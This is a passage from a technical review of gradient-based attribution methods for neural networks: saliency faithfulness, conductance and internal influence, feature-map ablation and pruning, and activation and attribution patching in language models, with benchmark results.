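Location and stability do not establish that a map is faithful to the network, since a classifier may rely on the background. Nishankar and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways, both of which compare the pixels' scores with the change in the network's output when some of the pixels are altered. The first measure could not distinguish the methods (p = 0.57). It changed only 224 input values at a time, less than 0.5% of the image.

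On the second measure, the plain gradient surprisingly scored highest of all the methods on four of the eight networks, including Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, where it was so poor at locating objects. SmoothGrad scored −0.27 on PVT-v2 and −0.33 on MaxViT-S, compared with 0.23 and 0.31 for the plain gradient. So smoothing may make a map look better and match the object more closely while making it a worse guide to the network. This evidence is tentative, because the differences between methods on this measure narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

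Nishankar and colleagues also ran the benchmark with only one random seed, on networks that are small by current standards (9 to 88 million parameters). They report that SmoothGrad ran faster than a single plain gradient, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that SmoothGrad averages many gradients.

For the older tests, Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network by how often the brightest pixel fell inside the box. The average correlation between pairs of networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. A method's success on ResNet-50 therefore only weakly predicts its success on a transformer.

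## Testing gradient scores for hidden units by removing the units

The most direct way to test a score for hidden units is to remove units from the network and check whether the output changes as much as the score predicts. Unlike the pixel tests, this doesn't require painting over parts of a photograph. But it has a similar problem, because the later layers have never run without the removed unit and may produce unpredictable results.

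### Internal influence and conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues ran this test on four scores. Two are familiar: the activation on its own, and gradient × activation. The other two follow the straight line from a baseline image to the actual image, as Integrated Gradients does. For a hidden unit with activation a_j, they are

internal influence = ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂a_j) dα

conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂a_j)·(da_j/dα) dα

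where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. Internal influence is the unit's average sensitivity along the line. Conductance weights the sensitivity at each point by how fast the unit's activation is changing there, so a unit whose activation never changes gets zero. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the change in the output between the baseline and the image.

For the small network from the first section, at (2, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are:

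| Unit | Internal influence | Conductance | Gradient × activation | Drop in S when the unit is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| h2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| h3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

S is a weighted sum of the three activations, so the sensitivities stay the same along the line. Internal influence therefore equals the plain sensitivity here and gives the silent unit h3 a high score. Conductance matches the effect of removal, but only because all three activations are zero at this baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1), h2 starts at 1 and has a conductance of −1, although removing it still raises S by 2.

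Conductance and gradient × activation differ most where the output has levelled off. In the earlier example with two clues, either of which was enough to keep the output at 1, let the clues be hidden units u and v that rise together from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, with an output of 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v). Gradient × activation is zero for both units, which correctly predicts that removing either one alone has no effect. The conductance of each is 0.5, which correctly divides the output between them, because the output rises during the first half of the line while both units grow at the same rate.

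### Removing feature maps one at a time

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the scores on GoogLeNet with 100 ImageNet photographs, scoring each of 5,484 feature maps as a whole. For each photograph and scoring method, they took the ten highest-scoring maps and removed them one at a time by setting the filter's bias to minus infinity, which keeps its ReLUs at zero. They then correlated the maps' scores with the resulting drops in the top class's score. They also ran the test on 100 sentences with a network that classifies text as positive or negative.

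| Score | Correlation with removal, GoogLeNet | Correlation with removal, sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Activation fails partly because it is never negative after a ReLU, so it can't show whether a unit raises or lowers the class score. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute internal influence's negative correlation to the factors it omits from the conductance formula. One is the difference between the word vectors and a baseline of zero, and the word vectors in this network have mostly negative values.

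They think the high correlation for gradient × activation is partly an artefact. Removing one feature map sets its activations to zero and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged, and gradient × activation is the first-order estimate of exactly that change's effect. Conductance estimates something else, and it scores lower on this test because it divides credit between redundant units. But the result is meaningful for someone who wants to know what removing one map would do, because it shows that the linear approximation usually holds in these networks even for a change as large as removal.

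It doesn't always hold. As with gradient × input, a bias in a later ReLU can make the score far too large. If a unit with an activation of 1.01 affects the output only through ReLU(a − 1), its gradient × activation is 1.01, a hundred times the actual drop. (Dhamdhere and colleagues give this example with an activation just below 1, where the gradient is in fact zero, but the problem is real just above 1.)

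The researchers also tested each score only on its own top ten maps, so a score could correlate perfectly with the effects of removing those ten and still miss the most important maps in the network.

### Removing several feature maps and selecting features

In a second experiment, the researchers counted how many feature maps they had to remove before GoogLeNet changed its prediction. When they removed maps in order of conductance, they had to remove 3.7 on average and never more than 16. When they instead removed the ten maps with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for only 5 of the 100 photographs. This is strong evidence for conductance over internal influence, but they did not report the same test for gradient × activation, which had done best in the first experiment.

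The third experiment tested whether the scores identify maps typical of a class. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five classes, such as five breeds of dog or five kinds of boat. They averaged each map's score over about 30 photographs per class, kept the highest-scoring maps, and trained a linear classifier on those alone. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Score used to choose the maps | Accuracy with 5 maps | With 10 | With 20 |
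|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 72.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

Conductance has a clear lead with five maps, but with 20 its lead over gradient × activation is about a dozen of roughly 400 test photographs. The experiment also measures something different from a removal test, since a map can carry good information about a class even if the original network hardly uses that information.

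### The case for internal influence

Internal influence comes from *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018), which defines it more generally as the average sensitivity of a unit over any distribution of inputs the user chooses. A single image gives the plain sensitivity. Averaging over all the images of a class shows which units matter to that class as a whole, and averaging along the line from a baseline to an image gives the version that Dhamdhere and colleagues tested. The user also chooses the output, which can be the difference between two class scores.

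One argument for this definition is that it lets the user stay with realistic inputs by averaging over real photographs. A line from a black image to a photograph passes through dim images unlike anything in the training data, and the network's behaviour on those images may mean little.

Leino and colleagues also prove that no other measure satisfies their five axioms. Their first axiom defines the importance of an input in a linear model as its coefficient. That assumes sensitivity is the right measure for linear models, so the proof can't persuade someone who thinks importance should also depend on the input's value. Leino and colleagues distinguish influence, which describes how sensitive an output is to a unit, from attribution, which divides the output among the units, and suspect that both have their uses. They find the demand that influence scores add up to the output "difficult to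 get behind".

In their main experiment, they ranked the 4,096 units of VGG16's first fully connected layer by influence on one class. They kept some of the units with the largest positive influence and some with the largest negative influence, and set the rest to zero. They then used the reduced network only to classify whether an image belonged to that class.

For five randomly chosen classes, the full network recognised an average of 46% of each class's images. When Leino and colleagues chose units by influence, the best reduced networks recognised 81% with less than a quarter of the layer's units. When they chose units by activation, the figure was 57%. About 1% of the units could be enough to match the full network when chosen by influence, compared with at least half when chosen by activation.

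A small set of units can therefore carry most of the information needed to recognise a class, and sensitivity can find such a set. But the improvement over the full network is less impressive than it looks, because removing units that support other classes makes a network more likely to choose the class in question, which by itself raises this measure. Leino and colleagues report that no network wrongly assigned an image to the class, but this is surprising for ImageNet and suggests that the test contained few difficult images from other classes. They also chose the numbers of units that gave the best results, and did not compare influence with gradient × activation.

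The same work shows that comparing two classes can identify units that respond to what distinguishes them. For photographs of sports cars, the researchers ranked the feature maps of a middle layer by their influence on the probability of "sports car" minus that of "convertible". In most of the photographs, the most influential map responded to the car's roof, where one would expect the two classes to differ.

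### Pruning as a practical test

Pruning is a practical test of these scores, because a good score should identify units a network can do without. Molchanov and colleagues removed each of the 4,224 feature maps of VGG-16 in turn and recorded the absolute change in the loss. They ranked the maps by this change, called the ranking the "oracle", and compared it with the rankings from several quicker scores, including the absolute value of gradient × activation. They repeated this with AlexNet and other data sets. The table gives rank correlations with the oracle.

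| Network and data | Gradient × activation, within layers | Across layers | Across layers, rescaled | Second derivatives, across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

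Gradient × activation ranks the feature maps within a layer fairly well, but for VGG-16 the raw scores are nearly useless for comparing maps across layers. Rescaling the scores within each layer fixes most of this problem, which suggests that the raw scores differ between layers for reasons unrelated to importance.

In the last row, for ImageNet, gradient × activation did worse than both the second-derivative score from *Optimal Brain Damage* and the size of the weights, which had a correlation of 0.67. Gradient × activation had its best results on networks trained on ImageNet and then adapted to a smaller task, possibly because these networks still contain filters with large weights that the new task does not need.

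The oracle is itself an imperfect guide to removing many maps. Molchanov and colleagues tried one version that ranked maps by the signed change in the loss, so the maps whose removal improved the network went first. Another version ranked them by the absolute size of the change, and it kept accuracy higher as more maps were removed. Removing a map that slightly harms the network may be a good idea on its own, but large changes in either direction seem to accumulate and destabilise the network.

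They removed one feature map at a time, retrained the network briefly, and recomputed the scores. AlexNet's accuracy on flowers fell only from 80.1% to 79.8% when 41% of the maps remained, and to 74.1% when 19.5% remained. For VGG-16 on birds, choosing maps by gradient × activation kept accuracy higher than choosing them by any other score at nearly every level of pruning.

Retraining makes such results hard to interpret, because a network that can recover from losing random units doesn't need a very accurate score. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned AlexNet on ImageNet, using gradient × activation was only 0 to 4 percentage points better than removing feature maps at random, comparing networks that needed the same amount of computation. Increasing the retraining between removals from 100 to 1,000 updates helped both methods significantly.

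*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) used a first-order score to choose which units to remove from ResNet-101. Removing them cut computation from 7.80 to 4.70 billion operations per image and raised the error only from 22.63% to 22.65%. Running time fell proportionally less than the operation count, by 17% for large batches of images. Pruning to 1.76 billion operations raised the error to 25.84%.

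A score can predict the immediate damage from removing parameters well and still be a poor predictor of accuracy after retraining. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) tested whether the first-order scores of the removed parameters predict this final accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.046, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.39) and has the wrong sign, since removing more important parameters should lower the accuracy. The correlation for the size of the weights was also indistinguishable from zero (−0.006, p = 0.91), so this experiment gives no reason to prefer either score, although the paper concludes that the first-order score fails while the size of the weights behaves as expected.

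### Units that matter to one class

Pruning studies usually judge a unit by its effect on the loss or accuracy over all classes, which can hide what the unit does. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single feature maps from an AlexNet that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing one map that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two drops come to about 0.1 points, roughly half of the overall drop.

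Similarly, removing a map that responded to waterfalls lowered the network's accuracy on that class by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, removing any one of more than half the maps lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point. The largest of 365 drops will always look large, partly by chance, because each class had only 200 test images. But removing the waterfall map lowered accuracy most on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs, which is hard to explain as noise.

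Zhou and colleagues then removed several maps in succession, each time choosing the one whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. Removing five maps lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number at random made almost no difference.

They did not test gradient scores, but their results show how much such scores depend on the choice of output. The bed map will probably rank low if the output is the average loss, but it should rank high if the output is the class score for "bedroom". Both rankings are valid, but someone who prunes by the first may end up with a network that can't recognise bedrooms.

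### Activation patching and attribution patching

Researchers who study language models, by contrast, remove units to find out which parts of the model produce a particular behaviour, such as recalling that Barcelona is in Spain. Setting a unit's activation to zero is a crude way to do this, because the unit may never otherwise take that value. Activation patching instead replaces the activation with the same unit's activation on another input.

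Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe the procedure with two texts. One names the city Barcelona and leaves the model to complete the country, and the other replaces Barcelona with Beijing. The researcher runs the model on the Beijing text and stores its activations. The researcher then runs it on the Barcelona text, swapping in the stored value for one unit at one token, and measures how much less probable "Spain" becomes. If the probability hardly changes, the unit does not carry the difference between the two cities. Swapping units that only help the model recognise that the text asks for a country has little effect, since they do the same thing in both texts.

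Let L be the loss on the original text, a_j the unit's activation there, and a_j′ its activation on the other text. The effect of patching the unit is

I_j = L(with a_j′ in place of a_j) − L

This takes one run of the model per unit and token. A text of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion such combinations in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from 2022. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces all those runs with an estimate:

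I_j ≈ (a_j′ − a_j)·(∂L/∂a_j)

The estimate requires one forward pass for each text and a single backward pass. It uses the same first-order approximation as gradient × activation, but the baseline is the unit's activation on the other text instead of zero.

In the small network, let (2, 1) be the original input and (1, 1) the other one, and let S replace the loss. The hidden activations are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Patching h1 should change S by (0 − 1) × 3 = −3, and patching h2 should change it by (1 − 2) × (−1) = 1. Both estimates are exact because S is linear in the hidden activations.

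### Where attribution patching fails

Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which attribution patching badly underestimates a unit's effect. The first is saturated attention. An attention head compares the current token's query, a list of numbers, with a similar list for each earlier token, called a key. A softmax turns the results into attention weights, which determine how much information the head takes from each token. When one token already gets nearly all the weight, small changes to its key barely change the weights.

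Suppose there are only two tokens, and the first token's attention score is 5 higher than the second's, which gives the first a weight of 0.993. Patching the first token's key changes the difference to −5, and its weight falls to 0.007, a true change of −0.987. But the slope of the softmax at the starting point is only 0.0066, so the straight-line estimate is −10 × 0.0066, or about −0.07. A head that switches almost all its attention from one token to another can therefore look unimportant.

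They fix this by computing this one step exactly. For each patched query or key, they recalculate the attention weights and multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights. They use a straight-line approximation only for the rest of the model. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

The second problem is cancellation. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so a unit can affect the answer both directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

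To counter this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, compute an estimate each time, and average the absolute values. When they block the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate reflects the direct effect. This requires about one backward pass per layer. Together, the two changes make up AtP*.

The researchers tested the methods on Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters and counted how many runs each method needed to find the units with the largest true effects. Attribution patching clearly beat every alternative that did not use gradients, such as patching random groups of units and comparing the results. AtP* was even better at finding the units that attribution patching missed. It helped less when the researchers averaged over many pairs of texts, because effects that cancel on one pair often do not cancel on another.

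After ranking units by gradient score, Kramár and colleagues go down the ranking and patch the top candidates to measure their actual effects. A 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues also recommends this step for gradient rankings. It removes units that the gradient overrated but doesn't find units it underrated, because those near the bottom of the ranking are never patched individually. To account for these, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining units and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any unit they have missed.

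Averaging gradients along a path is another response to saturation. In the attention example, the slope is steep halfway between 5 and −5, and averaging it over the whole interval gives the correct change of −0.987. Arora and colleagues describe two ways to do this for hidden units. One multiplies the unit's average gradient, which is its internal influence, by its total change in activation. The other, conductance, multiplies the gradient by the change in activation at each step and adds up the products. They find that the two agree closely in language models. Internal influence therefore seems to have fallen short in the removal tests mainly because it leaves out how much the unit's activation changes.

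### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 to compare such methods on common tasks. Its localisation track has 12 pairs of a language model and a task. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The methods rank whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which are the layers of ordinary hidden units that alternate with attention.

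The test keeps the top-ranked parts and replaces the activations of all the others with their activations from a second input. It then measures how far the model still scores the original answer above the second input's answer. The result is scaled so that replacing every part's activations gives 0 and the intact model gives 1. The benchmark's main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of this result as the share of parts kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. A random ranking scores about 0.25.

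CPR can exceed 1, because removing only the parts that work against an answer makes the model favour that answer more strongly than it did when intact. A high CPR therefore does not mean that the reduced model faithfully imitates the intact one. CPR also gives most of its weight to large sets of parts. Arora and colleagues added a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the model still favours the right answer and gives more weight to small sets.

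They compared gradient methods with learned masks. A mask gives each part of the model a number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend of its normal and patched activations. Training adjusts these numbers so that the model keeps its answer while relying on few parts. Their own method, Matryoshka Attribution, trains a single ranking for sets of every size. They also ran a version of the benchmark on single MLP units at single tokens, using Llama on eight tasks. The averages in the last two columns are calculated from their results for the individual tasks.

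| Method | CPR, heads and blocks | Compactness, heads and blocks | CPR, single units | Compactness, single units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.46 | 0.15 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Older learned mask | 1.48 | 0.31 | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 6.22 | 0.56 |

Attribution patching, also called "gradient × input", ranks heads and blocks barely better than chance on several tasks. Averaging over ten points nearly triples its CPR. Five points are too few, giving a CPR of 0.82, and thirty do no better than ten. The rankings from gradient × input and the better methods disagree mainly about the MLP blocks. Nanda had suggested that attribution patching might do worse on large components, since patching a whole block is a bigger change and the linear approximation is less likely to hold.

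The results for single units fit this explanation. In these results, gradient × input has the same CPR as Integrated Gradients, even though it uses one gradient per example instead of ten. Integrated Gradients is still better at finding small sets.

AtP* brought almost no improvement over attribution patching on heads and blocks. On the eight pairs for which Arora and colleagues report both methods, AtP* and Kramár and colleagues' version of attribution patching each average a CPR of 0.87. One likely reason is that AtP* corrects for saturated attention in queries and keys, which this benchmark does not rank separately. Both methods score higher than the 0.50 for gradient × input on the same pairs, perhaps because Kramár and colleagues discard the sign of the effect. A ranking without signs keeps parts that count against an answer as well as parts that support it, which would hold CPR close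 to 1.

Changing the gradient itself can also help. Relevance patching, which Jafari and colleagues proposed in 2025, multiplies the change in activation by a gradient propagated back through the model using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. It reached a CPR of 0.72 on heads and blocks. According to Arora and colleagues, work in 2026 showed that it effectively finds the individual MLP units behind a range of behaviours.

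Actually patching each part, one at a time, gave an average CPR of only about 1.15, lower than Integrated Gradients. So even a perfect estimate of each part's separate effect would not get the best score on this test, which keeps and patches parts in groups. One reason is that some parts are redundant, so patching any one of them alone changes nothing, but patching them all destroys the behaviour. Averaging the gradient along a path from one input to the other partly accounts for these combinations, because all the parts change together along the path.

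A learned mask goes further, since its training repeatedly patches large groups and adjusts the ranking according to the result. As of September 2026, a version of Matryoshka Attribution that scores the connections between parts leads the benchmark's official ranking with a score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method's training is very close to what CPR measures, so its advantage may not carry over to other uses of a ranking. On compactness, the method matches Integrated Gradients for heads and blocks and is slightly behind for single units, although a variant that trains more often on small sets closes that gap.

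The difference in computation is smaller than one might expect. For heads and blocks, Matryoshka Attribution used 500 backward passes per task, while gradient × input used one per example, or between 100 and 1,000 per task.
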